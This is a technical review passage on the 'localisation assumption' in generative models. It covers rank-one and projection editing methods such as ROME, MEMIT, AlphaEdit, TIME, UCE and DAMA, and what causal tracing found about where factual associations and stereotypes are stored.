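# Are biased and false associations in generative models stored in specific weight matrices? The localisation assumption and its evidence

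## What would it mean for an association to be stored in one weight matrix?

A generative model is a neural network that produces text or images. It learns associations from its training data, which are links between a subject and an attribute, such as the Space Needle and Seattle, nurses and women, or roses and the colour red. Some of these links are true, but others are false, out of date or stereotyped. Retraining a large model to change one link is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change it directly. This is called model editing, and it alters some of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) while leaving the rest alone.

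Many editing methods first locate an association in a model's weights and then edit the weights there, often in one matrix or a handful. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Such methods rely on the localisation assumption, which is that an association sits in a small, identifiable part of the weights and that this part is the one to edit. Papers word this assumption more or less strongly. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes the object of an edit as "the weight matrix identified as storing this fact", while *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) says more mildly that models hold facts in a "distributed but partially localizable form". Whether either description is right depends on what one means by "association" and "stored".

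### What counts as an association

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives the example (Rome, is located in, Italy). A model has the association if, given a prompt with the subject and relation, it assigns the object a high probability, p(o | s, r). In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

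The triple describes the network's behaviour, not its internal structure, and a researcher has to decide which prompts count as requests for the same fact. Hase and colleagues treated "is situated in" as a paraphrase of "is located in", so an edit about Paris made with one wording should also apply to the other. The model should still place Marseille in France, since Marseille is a different subject with the same relation and object.

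A plain false fact fits the form best. If a model completed the sentence about the Space Needle with "Paris", a correction would replace the wrong object with the right one. The main experiments instead replace true facts with false ones. CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built and Hase and colleagues reused, supplies a false target for each prompt, so a successful edit makes the model wrong. Starting from true facts has a practical purpose. Hase and colleagues kept only the 652 facts that their model already completed correctly, to be sure that the model held something to locate.

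Outdated facts fit this notation less well. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* includes the triple (United States, President, Donald Trump), which is true in 2026 but will eventually become false without any change in the model. The triple has no place for a date. A correction has to change the answer to "The president of the United States is" while keeping Trump associated with his years in office, so it involves two associations, but the notation shows only one.

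With a stereotype the form begins to strain. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "A photo of a CEO" and found female figures in 4% of the images. No single image among the other 96% is an error, since plenty of chief executives are men. The fault lies in the proportion: a stereotype is a skew in the distribution over objects, and it shows only across many outputs. A language model has the same kind of skew if it makes "she" far likelier than "he" after a sentence about a nurse. Orgad and colleagues scored each profession p by

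$$\Delta_p = \frac{|F_p - 50|}{50},$$

where F_p is the percentage of female figures. An even split scores 0 and a single gender scores 1, which puts the CEO at 0.92. The target of 50% is a choice (one could also aim at the real share of women in the job), and the measure recognises only two genders, a limit that they acknowledge. Correction also becomes a matter of degree, and it can overshoot. Their edit for "teacher" took the share of women from 84.8% to 35.2%.

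Orgad and colleagues use the term "implicit assumption" for an attribute that an image model supplies although the prompt does not state it. For example, the prompt "a pack of roses" yields red roses. A researcher can write this as (rose, colour, red), but has to add the relation because the prompt contains none. The unedited model draws blue roses when the prompt specifies blue, so the edit changes a default and does not correct anything false. Many such defaults are useful, such as a blue sky. Orgad and colleagues also treat the stereotypical gender of a doctor as an implicit assumption.

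Most of the evidence concerns the most clearly defined associations in this range. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that editing research centres on factual triples because they are the easiest to work with, having a clear unit, a target output and established metrics. Whether the patterns found there hold for other kinds of learning remains open, so finding where a model stores the location of the Space Needle does not establish where it stores a stereotype about nurses.

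### Where an association could sit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and the vector then passes through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block adds something from attention and something from a feed-forward layer (also MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, the running total after block ℓ is

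$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where h′ is the total once attention has made its addition.

The embedding matrix is the first candidate. It could hold a link between "nurse" and "female", since a common word often has its own token. But it can hardly hold the location of the Space Needle, because that name reaches the model in pieces such as "Need" and "le", which also appear in other words, and later parts of the model have to combine them.

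Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head has a query matrix and a key matrix, which settle how much each earlier token counts, and a value matrix and an output matrix, which settle what comes across from it. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. In its classic form, leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h),$$

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The second matrix, W₂, is the down-projection matrix, and this is the one that ROME edits. Meng and colleagues treat it as an associative memory: a vector that represents the subject goes in (the memory key) and a vector that represents a property of the subject comes out (the memory value). Attention keys and values are something else, despite the names. Meng and colleagues also note that any linear operation can work as a store of this kind. The description on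 its own therefore gives no reason to look for facts in W₂ and not in an attention matrix. Experiments have to supply the reason.

The original experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, older models with this plain design. Barez and colleagues list the variants that have since become common. Llama 3 has gated feed-forward layers, which use three matrices instead of two. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, so the same name might pass through different matrices in different contexts.

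In a text-to-image model, a text encoder such as CLIP or T5 turns the prompt into one vector per token. A second network, either a U-Net or a diffusion transformer, starts from random noise and turns it into an image step by step. In the classic design, the text enters this second network through cross-attention. The queries come from the image in progress, and the text vectors pass through a key matrix and a value matrix. The keys determine which word affects which region of the image, and the values determine what the word contributes. Both matrices act only on the text, so their output for a given prompt is the same at every step and for every image, which is why Orgad and colleagues chose to edit them. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, spread over 16 layers.

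That choice leaves several other places where the association could be stored. Self-attention lets regions of the image exchange information, and the convolutional layers of a U-Net or the feed-forward layers of a diffusion transformer process each region further. These layers could store what a rose looks like, while cross-attention only passes on the word. Some diffusion transformers have no separate cross-attention and run text and image vectors through shared attention layers. The text encoder is also a candidate. To turn roses blue, the 2023 method of Orgad and colleagues took the vector for "roses" from the prompt "a pack of blue roses" and discarded the vector for "blue". The colour survived because the encoder had already mixed it into the vector for "roses". The encoder might also mix in a gender that the prompt doesn't state.

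### Activations and weights

Weights are the same for every input, whereas an activation is a vector the model computes for one input, at one token and one layer. Causal tracing, the best-known way of looking for facts, works on activations. It damages the input, restores one internal state from an undamaged run, and measures how much of the original answer returns. Editing changes weights. Meng and colleagues kept the two methods separate in 2022, tracing activations first and then treating the weight edit as a further test.

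Suppose that restoring a state in the middle of the network brings back the answer "Seattle". By the equation above, that state is a sum of everything the earlier blocks have written, so the weights responsible could be in any of them. They could also be in later blocks, because the state may carry only the identity of the subject, "this is the Space Needle", which later matrices then link to a city. In the extreme case, restoring the undamaged embeddings of the whole name brings the answer back completely, but nobody would conclude that the embeddings of "Space", "Need" and "le" store the tower's location. Tracing also cannot show what an edit would do to other facts, because restoring an activation affects one run, while a changed matrix acts on every input that passes through it.

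The inference also fails in reverse. Because blocks add their contributions together, an edited matrix can write a vector that promotes "Paris" strongly enough to outweigh the other blocks' contributions towards "Seattle". The answer then changes even though the old association is still stored elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "localised"

A survey released in August 2026, before peer review, distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "localised". Each claim needs its own evidence.

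Representational localisation concerns where information is present in a model. Suppose a small classifier receives only a few internal units, such as some neurons, and predicts from them which city a landmark is in. If it does so reliably for landmarks outside its training set, and clearly better than suitable controls, the information is present in those units. Showing that it is mainly there also requires showing that other sets of the same size, or all the remaining units, do worse. Barez and colleagues warn that decoding of this kind shows what a representation contains, but not whether later computation uses it. The result also depends on the choice of unit. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so an association can look scattered across neurons and yet be compact along a direction that combines many of them.

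Causal localisation requires an intervention. Units are necessary if switching them off makes the answer "Seattle" disappear, and sufficient, given the rest of the network, if restoring them in a damaged run brings it back. In a network with two routes to the same answer, each route may be sufficient and neither necessary. Barez and colleagues expect such redundancy in transformers, which usually have more parameters than they need. A causal claim should therefore specify the intervention behind it, and showing that one place matters most requires trying the same intervention in other places.

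Editable localisation means that changing a small region of the weights changes the association, holds up under paraphrase and leaves other behaviour intact. The usual criteria for a good edit can mislead here. One criterion in *KnowledgeDebugger* is locality, which requires the change to stay within a small subset of parameters. An edit that meets it is local because its designer made it so, and its locality is therefore not a finding about the model. Hase and colleagues add that a successful edit alone does not show that success rises with the strength of the localisation, that the region was necessary, or that it was the best one available. Testing those claims requires running the same kind of update on other regions, with the same optimisation, number of parameters and scoring. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2024) gives a case where this comparison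 matters. The evidence from editing looked strong, but optimal edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as aligning the full model. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. Theirs is a single worked example in a workshop paper, but it is enough to show that the inference is unsafe.

All three claims also depend on how small a region must be to count as local. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, while the edit to Stable Diffusion changed two matrices in each of 16 layers. Both are treated as local, but evidence that is enough to support the looser claim may be irrelevant to the stricter one.

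### The assumption as a chain

Taken apart in this way, the localisation assumption is a series of claims:

1. The association is one thing. Different prompts that ask for it draw on the same weights.
2. Those weights lie together in a small region, and no second copy elsewhere could supply the answer.
3. The search method finds that region, including the step from activations to weights.
4. Editing there works better than the same edit elsewhere.
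5. The edit changes the association for every prompt that should reach it, and spares its neighbours.
6. What holds for facts also holds for stereotypes and for the defaults of image models.

In the founding paper, Meng and colleagues located factual associations in the middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name. But they also conjectured that any one of those layers could store a given fact equally well, which conflicts with the idea that each fact has a single right matrix.

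Some of these claims can be false while others are true. An edit might work best at a certain layer for reasons unrelated to storage, so the fourth claim could hold even if the second and third were false. That would be enough for someone who only wants a model to give the current president's name. But showing that an edit has removed a stereotype, rather than merely outweighed it on the prompts tested, requires the earlier claims to be true as well.

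## How do rank-one and projection edits work, and what do they assume?

Rank-one editing rests on an idea that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each published in 1972, the linear associative memory. A matrix W stores a memory key k together with its memory value v whenever

$$Wk = v.$$

### A matrix used as a memory

Suppose first that the keys all have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. One can then build the memory by adding one term for each pair:

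$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T.$$

Each term is a column vector times a row vector, which gives a rank-one matrix whose columns are all multiples of v and whose rows are all multiples of k. Multiplying W by a stored key returns the matching value exactly, because that key's dot product with every other key is zero.

This memory soon runs out of room, since a space of N dimensions has only N directions at right angles. Kohonen's solution was to allow overlapping keys and accept small errors. Put the keys side by side in a matrix K and the values in a matrix V. The best memory is the W that makes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible, and it satisfies

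$$WKK^T = VK^T.$$

In such a memory, all the pairs are stored across the same matrix entries. So even on this view, an association may be local to a matrix but not to particular entries within it.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this idea to edit StyleGAN2, a network that generates images in a single pass. They treated one of its convolutional layers as the memory. Each key was the feature vector at one location in the image, and each value was the small patch of features the layer produced around that location. By changing what certain keys retrieved, they made the model draw trees growing out of the tops of towers and hats on horses' heads. The edits applied to every image the model generated afterwards.

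They changed only one layer to limit overfitting. Training all the weights on a few examples made the generator copy those examples without learning a general rule. Restricting the change to one layer, and then to one direction within it, reduced this problem. They also described each layer as storing rules as key-value pairs, but the case for a small edit did not depend on that description.

### The ROME update

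Meng and colleagues applied the same algebra to the down-projection matrix of a language model. They assumed that W is already the best memory for some existing K and V. They then looked for a new matrix W′ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible but maps one chosen key k\* exactly to a new value v\*. This is least squares with one constraint. Introducing a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

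$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

Subtracting the equation that the old W satisfies removes V. Writing C for KKᵀ, and assuming that C has an inverse, one obtains

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

The condition W′k\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the matrix's current output. C is the covariance of the keys without the mean subtracted, and it describes which directions the keys usually take and which tend to occur together. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors, collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model and taking every token, not only names.

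The effect on any other key k follows directly:

$$W'k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}.$$

Every input receives some share s(k) of the same correction. The share is 1 for k\*. For the edit to work well, the share should be close to 1 whenever the same subject appears in another sentence and close to 0 for other subjects. We can infer little from the rank of the change about how many inputs it affects.

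### A worked example

Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The edit should send k\* = (1, 0) to v\* = (0, 1), so the correction is (−1, 1). A bystander key, (0.6, 0.8), represents another subject whose output should stay the same.

If C is also the identity, the bystander's share is 0.6. Its output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), which is a large side effect. Now suppose that the two coordinates tend to be large together in the model's inputs, so that

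$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix becomes

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 \\ 1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It still sends k\* exactly to (0, 1), but the bystander's share falls to 0.12 and its output moves only to (0.48, 0.92).

Using the correlated C protects the bystander but disturbs some other keys. The key (0, 1) would have kept its output with C as the identity, but with the correlated C its output moves to (0.6, 0.4). This key is unusual under the correlated statistics because one coordinate is large while the other is zero, and the formula reduces disturbance to common keys by allowing more disturbance to unusual ones. Averaged over all inputs with these statistics, the squared disturbance falls from 2 to 1.28, a much smaller improvement than the bystander's. The covariance therefore limits the average damage but does not guarantee protection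 for any particular neighbour of the edited subject.

### Where the key and the value come from

The formula needs k\* and v\* as inputs. To find k\* for the Space Needle, Meng and colleagues ran the name through the model after each of 20 short random texts, recorded the vector entering the down-projection matrix at the name's last token, and averaged these vectors. Leaving out the random texts lowered the overall editing score from 89.2 to 86.1, because the key then fitted only a single context.

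A key obtained this way represents the subject but not the relation, because GPT-style models process text from left to right. At the end of "The Space Needle", the model has not yet processed "is in the city of". The new value therefore has to encode the relation and the object together, as a property of the subject. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) instead applies the same rank-one edit with a key that represents the relation, and the algebra works equally well for either choice.

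Meng and colleagues found v\* by gradient descent. They kept all the weights fixed and replaced the output of the chosen feed-forward layer, at the last token of the name, with a vector that they adjusted for at most 20 steps until the rest of the network predicted "Paris". An additional term kept the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, to guard against what they call essence drift, in which the model starts describing the subject as a different kind of thing. In one of their tests of a rival method, constrained fine-tuning, an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland also led the model to describe the island as a university campus.

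The new value is therefore a vector that makes the later layers produce the desired output. It need not resemble anything that training would have put in the matrix. The old value, Wk\*, is just the matrix's current output, and the formula subtracts it whether or not that output is a stored association with Seattle.

### The least-squares family

An exact constraint suits a single association. For many at once, editors usually drop the exactness and trade the new pairs off against the old weights. They minimise

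$$\sum_i \|W'k_i - v_i\|^2 + \alpha\,\|W' - W\|^2,$$

where α sets how strongly the matrix should stay as it was. The solution is

$$W' = \Big(\alpha W + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(\alpha I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1},$$

with I as the identity matrix. In the worked example, α = 0.1 would send k\* to about (0.09, 0.91), so the edit falls slightly short of its target. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) derives ROME and its successor MEMIT from one shared objective, to preserve old outputs and memorise new ones. ROME enforces the new pair exactly, while MEMIT fits new pairs by least squares. For image models, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise gives least squares as the general form of edits that a formula can compute without further training.

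Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT because repeated single edits broke down. After 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J, one after another, the model gave only 21.0% of the new answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts had fallen from 27.0% to 0.9%. MEMIT inserts the whole batch together. With the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the remaining errors in R, its change to one layer is

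$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

MEMIT uses C₀ in place of αI. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000, so it protects directions common in ordinary text more than rare ones. On the same 10,000 facts, MEMIT reached 96.7% accuracy on the edited facts and 26.6% on unrelated facts.

MEMIT also spreads each association over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first optimises a target for the running total at layer 8. It then edits the layers in order so that each contributes a roughly equal part of the change, recomputing the keys each time because an edit to one layer alters the inputs of the next. The method requires only that the layers together can produce the new vector, not that each fact has one correct matrix to edit.

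Methods for editing image models apply the same formula to different matrices. TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), by Orgad and colleagues, changes the attention key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer. The memory key is the text vector for "roses", and the memory value is the output the matrix should produce from it. For the attention key matrix, this output is an attention key. TIME uses the unedited matrix's output for "roses" in the blue-roses prompt as the target, so it needs no optimisation to find one.

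The αI term in TIME holds back change equally in all directions, whatever they represent. An edit that makes doctors female may therefore affect teachers as well. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the general term with an explicit list of concepts to preserve. In their method, UCE, both α terms give way to sums over that list:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{i\in E} v_i c_i^T + \sum_{j\in P} W c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j\in P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1},$$

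where E contains the concepts to edit, P those to preserve, and c is a concept's text vector. If P holds one vector along each axis of the space, the formula becomes TIME's with α equal to 1. With too few concepts on the lists, the matrix in the second bracket has no inverse, and *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds a newer concept eraser on UCE, describes a further term in the objective that guarantees one.

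To correct a stereotype, UCE needs a target output that produces a balanced mix of images. Gandikota and colleagues start from the model's current output for "doctor" and add amounts of the outputs for attributes such as "white", "asian" and "black". They repeatedly generate images, measure the proportions and adjust the amounts until each proportion is within 0.05 of the desired one. Once a profession reaches its desired proportions, they add it to the list of concepts to preserve. As with v\* in ROME, the target is chosen according to what the rest of the model produces from it.

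Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present DiffQuickFix in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. This method edits the text encoder instead, applying the least-squares form to the output matrix of the first self-attention layer, which their tracing had singled out.

| Editor | Matrix changed | Memory key | Source of the new value | What limits other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
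| ROME | One feed-forward down-projection | Subject's vector at its last token | Optimisation | Covariance of ordinary keys |
| MEMIT | Down-projections in several layers | The same, layer by layer | Optimisation, then divided among the layers | Covariance of ordinary keys |
| TIME | Key and value matrices of all cross-attention layers | Text vector of a word in the plain prompt | The old matrix's output for the same word in the detailed prompt | General penalty on change |
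| UCE | Key and value matrices of cross-attention layers | Text vector of the concept | The old matrix's output for another concept or a mixture | List of preserved concepts |
| DiffQuickFix | Output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer | Vector entering that matrix at the last subject token | The old matrix's output for the replacement caption | General penalty on change |

These formulas are still in use. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) takes UCE and LocoEdit as baselines. Both methods run on several types of image model without retraining. LocoEdit makes the same kind of edit as UCE, but only in the cross-attention layers most responsible for a concept, so unlike UCE, it has to find those layers first.

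### Removing a direction

A projection edit has neither a new key nor a new value. One picks a direction in the output space, written as a vector u of length 1, and removes it from everything the matrix writes:

$$W' = (I - uu^T)W = W - u\,(W^Tu)^T.$$

The right-hand side is again a column times a row, so this is also a rank-one change. But its row vector comes from W itself, without using statistics of ordinary inputs to limit the change. Every input whose output had a component along u loses that component, and the edit puts nothing in its place. With W as the identity and u = (1, 0), the edited matrix maps the bystander (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8) and k\* to (0, 0).

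This makes projection a natural tool for a bias that affects many subjects. If u separated "he" from "she" in a layer's output, one edit would remove that difference from the output for nurses, mechanics and every other profession, without anyone having to list them. It would also remove the difference for "mother" and "king", where gender is part of the word's meaning, because once the direction is chosen, the edit cannot distinguish these words from the professions.

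Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, built their method, DAMA, on this kind of edit. For each of a set of prompts about professions, they optimised a feed-forward output that would lead the model to "he", "she" or "they". They then used partial least squares, a statistical method, to find the output directions that best linked the prompts to those gendered values. DAMA removes these directions from the feed-forward output matrices of successive layers. In LLaMA 7B, the edit covered layers 21 to 29 and removed 256 directions, so the change to each matrix can have rank up to 256. Removing them also weakened the effect of a word's literal gender on the model's choice of pronoun.

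Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that multiplying by the projection gives the matrix that best fits the keys and values, among all matrices whose outputs for those keys avoid the removed directions. The proof applies to a matrix that is the best least-squares memory, so to use it on a trained model they assume that training has produced such a matrix. The edit changes only the outputs of the matrices it is applied to. Attention and the unedited feed-forward layers can still add a gendered component to the running total.

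### Projecting the update instead

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, use a projection for nearly the opposite purpose. AlphaEdit starts with an update in the style of MEMIT and removes from it whatever would affect existing associations. Let K₀ hold the keys to preserve, and let P be the projection onto the directions in which none of those keys has any component. (These directions form the null space of K₀.) Multiplying an update Δ by P on the right gives

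$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

because PK₀ is zero. The matrix's output for every preserved key therefore stays exactly as it was. A projection edit multiplies W on the left and deletes part of its output, but AlphaEdit leaves W alone and restricts the inputs to which the added change responds.

In the worked example, suppose the bystander (0.6, 0.8) is the only key to preserve. An update restricted to the direction perpendicular to it can still send k\* to (0, 1), and the bystander's output now stays at exactly (0.6, 0.8). The key (0, 1), which is not preserved, moves to (0.75, 0.25). AlphaEdit also penalises the size of the update, so it would not move k\* all the way to (0, 1). If the key (0, 1) also had to be preserved, no free direction would remain and no edit would be possible.

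The same problem arises in large models. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and with that many keys, almost no direction is completely unused. They therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the keys use it, is at most 0.01. The proof assumes that free directions are completely unused, so the guarantee is only approximate with this cut-off.

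The AlphaEdit results fit that reading. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 (8B) with facts from CounterFact, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited facts, against 65.7% for MEMIT. On neighbouring subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, AlphaEdit scored 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. Preserving one matrix's output on a sample of keys therefore did not preserve the model's answers about every subject close to an edited one.

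### What the algebra does not show

Several of these derivations assume that the matrix already stores something. Meng and colleagues take W to be the best least-squares memory of earlier key-value pairs, and the MEMIT paper supposes that pretraining has produced such a memory. But any matrix meets this condition, for any set of keys, if the stored values are defined as its current outputs, V = WK, because it then fits them without error. Fang and colleagues define the values to preserve in this way. The condition would be a real claim about the model only if someone first specified the values independently, for instance as vectors that encode cities, and then checked that the matrix produced them.

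One can also derive the ROME formula without mentioning storage. Among all changes Δ that make the matrix map k\* to v\*, the one that alters its outputs least, on average over ordinary inputs, is the same rank-one update. Bau and colleagues start from an objective of this kind, which penalises differences between the layer's old and new outputs. The formula works even if W is all zeros and so holds no associations, since the edited matrix still maps k\* to v\* exactly.

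The algebra gives an update for any chosen matrix, key and value, so the range of successful targets is little evidence on its own that associations are stored in the edited matrices. Gandikota and colleagues describe their formula as "applicable to any linear projection layer". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several different matrices in Mamba, a non-transformer language model. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, taking the last token of the phrase that describes an action as the key. It edits a software library's default layer and does no causal tracing.

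The update changes the model's answers only if the input to the matrix also distinguishes the subject from others and something later in the network responds to the new output. Both conditions can hold for a matrix that had no part in producing the old answer. Meng and colleagues argue that inserting a fact would demonstrate an understanding of how the model stores facts if the edit also carried over to paraphrases and spared other subjects. But by the formula for s(k), carrying over requires the subject's key to stay similar across sentences, and sparing other subjects requires their keys to differ from it in the directions that C⁻¹ emphasises. These requirements concern how the model represents subjects when they reach the matrix, so meeting them doesn't show whether the link to Seattle was in that matrix, in another one, or spread over many.

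## How does causal tracing work, and what did it find about facts?

Causal tracing compares runs of a model on damaged and undamaged input to find the internal states that matter for one answer. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It is a form of activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. Vig and colleagues had used activation patching in 2020 to study gender bias in language models.

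### Three runs on one prompt

Hase and colleagues show the procedure on GPT-J with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model splits this into nine tokens, and the first four ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") make up the name.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves the internal state for each token at each layer.

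In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the four name tokens and leaves the other five unchanged. The model still has the part of the prompt about which city something is in, but it can no longer identify the thing named. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At a chosen token and layer, the researcher replaces the state with the one saved from the clean run, then lets the model continue. Later states that depend on the restored one change too, and the rest stay damaged. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state held enough information to bring the answer back. GPT-J has 28 layers, so testing every state for this prompt takes 252 such runs.

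Let s be the subject, r the relation, o the correct object and h the restored state. The tracing effect is the gain in probability from the restoration:

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, h) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r).$$

Researchers often divide the tracing effect by how much the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer, p(o | s, r) − p(o | s_noise, r), so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means complete recovery. For the Space Needle prompt, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" by 0.922. A state that raised it from 0.001 to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.461, which is half of what was lost.

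### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, with 1,000 facts that it already completed correctly. They set the noise at three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings and repeated each prompt with ten samples of it. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. (The Space Needle prompt, at 92.3% in GPT-J, is an unusually confident case.)

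They restored three kinds of state: the running total at one token and layer, the outputs of feed-forward layers, and the outputs of attention layers. Restoration had the largest effects at two sites, an early one at the last token of the subject's name and a late one at the end of the prompt.

| What they restored | Where | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One running total | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
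| Ten feed-forward outputs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | 8.0 |

The noise had removed about 18.6 points, so the best single state at the early site recovered nearly half of the loss. (An appendix to the paper gives a smaller gain for this state, about 6.5 points.)

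The largest attention effect, at the late site, exceeds the largest feed-forward effect. But strong effects at the end of the prompt are expected, because the model computes its prediction from the final state of the last token, and restoring that state recovers the answer completely in any model. The early site was the surprising discovery, because many layers of computation still follow it.

Meng and colleagues also tested the role of feed-forward layers at the early site. They recorded these layers' outputs at the chosen token in the corrupted run, then restored a clean hidden state at that token while holding the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. If a restored state works through the feed-forward layers above it, this should remove its effect. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs in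 the same way produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

The researchers interpreted this as evidence that middle feed-forward layers turn a representation of the name into information about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. However, the test froze the feed-forward layers together, so it supports a role for a range of layers but doesn't show which of them matter most.

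### Windows of layers

Three rows of the table come from restoring ten layers at once. Meng and colleagues chose this window because restoring a single feed-forward or attention output had "generally negligible effects", which suggested to them that the information builds up across layers. A window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22 and so includes ten down-projection matrices, whereas ROME edits only one.

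The size of the window also affects how sharp the peak looks. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL one at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. They compared this sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. Restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15.

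They suggest two reasons for the gap. Restoring a window of layers may keep out damaged information that would otherwise enter between them, or several layers may together produce an effect that none of them can produce alone. Either way, the result applies to the window as a whole. They recommend trying single layers first.

In a mixture-of-experts model, even a single layer is too coarse a unit for locating facts. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) restored the output of one mixture-of-experts layer at the last token of the prompt, then restored the contributions of individual experts within it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, one expert in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of that layer's average effect. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, the expert they had selected using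 other facts recovered less than the other active expert, but restoring the active pair together worked better than restoring other pairs.

These results concern the late site, because Lu and colleagues intervened only at the last token. They also held the model's choice of experts fixed, and state that the effects "do not identify knowledge storage".

### Facts that peak elsewhere

An average over 1,000 facts can peak at layer 17 even if many individual facts peak elsewhere. When Meng and colleagues picked the best feed-forward window for each fact separately, the probability of the correct answer recovered to 23.6% on average, close to the 27.0% in the undamaged run. With the window at the average peak, it recovered to only 15.0%. Part of this difference is statistical, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value. But the paper's individual traces show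 that the differences between facts are real.

When GPT-2 XL predicted the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. Its prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters did not depend on the word "Electric", and its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame". In another trace, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model apparently predicted that a person played the piano because the prompt contained the word "performing". Hase and colleagues also found many facts in GPT-J whose traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the usual range for editing.

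The piano and Madame examples also raise a doubt about the sample. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) points out that the 2022 conclusion rests on prompts that GPT-2 XL completes accurately. A model can be accurate because it has learned something about a particular person, or because a French title makes a French city a good guess. Tracing the second kind of answer shows where the model processes the cue, but the model may have no stored association with that person.

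### Noise or another subject

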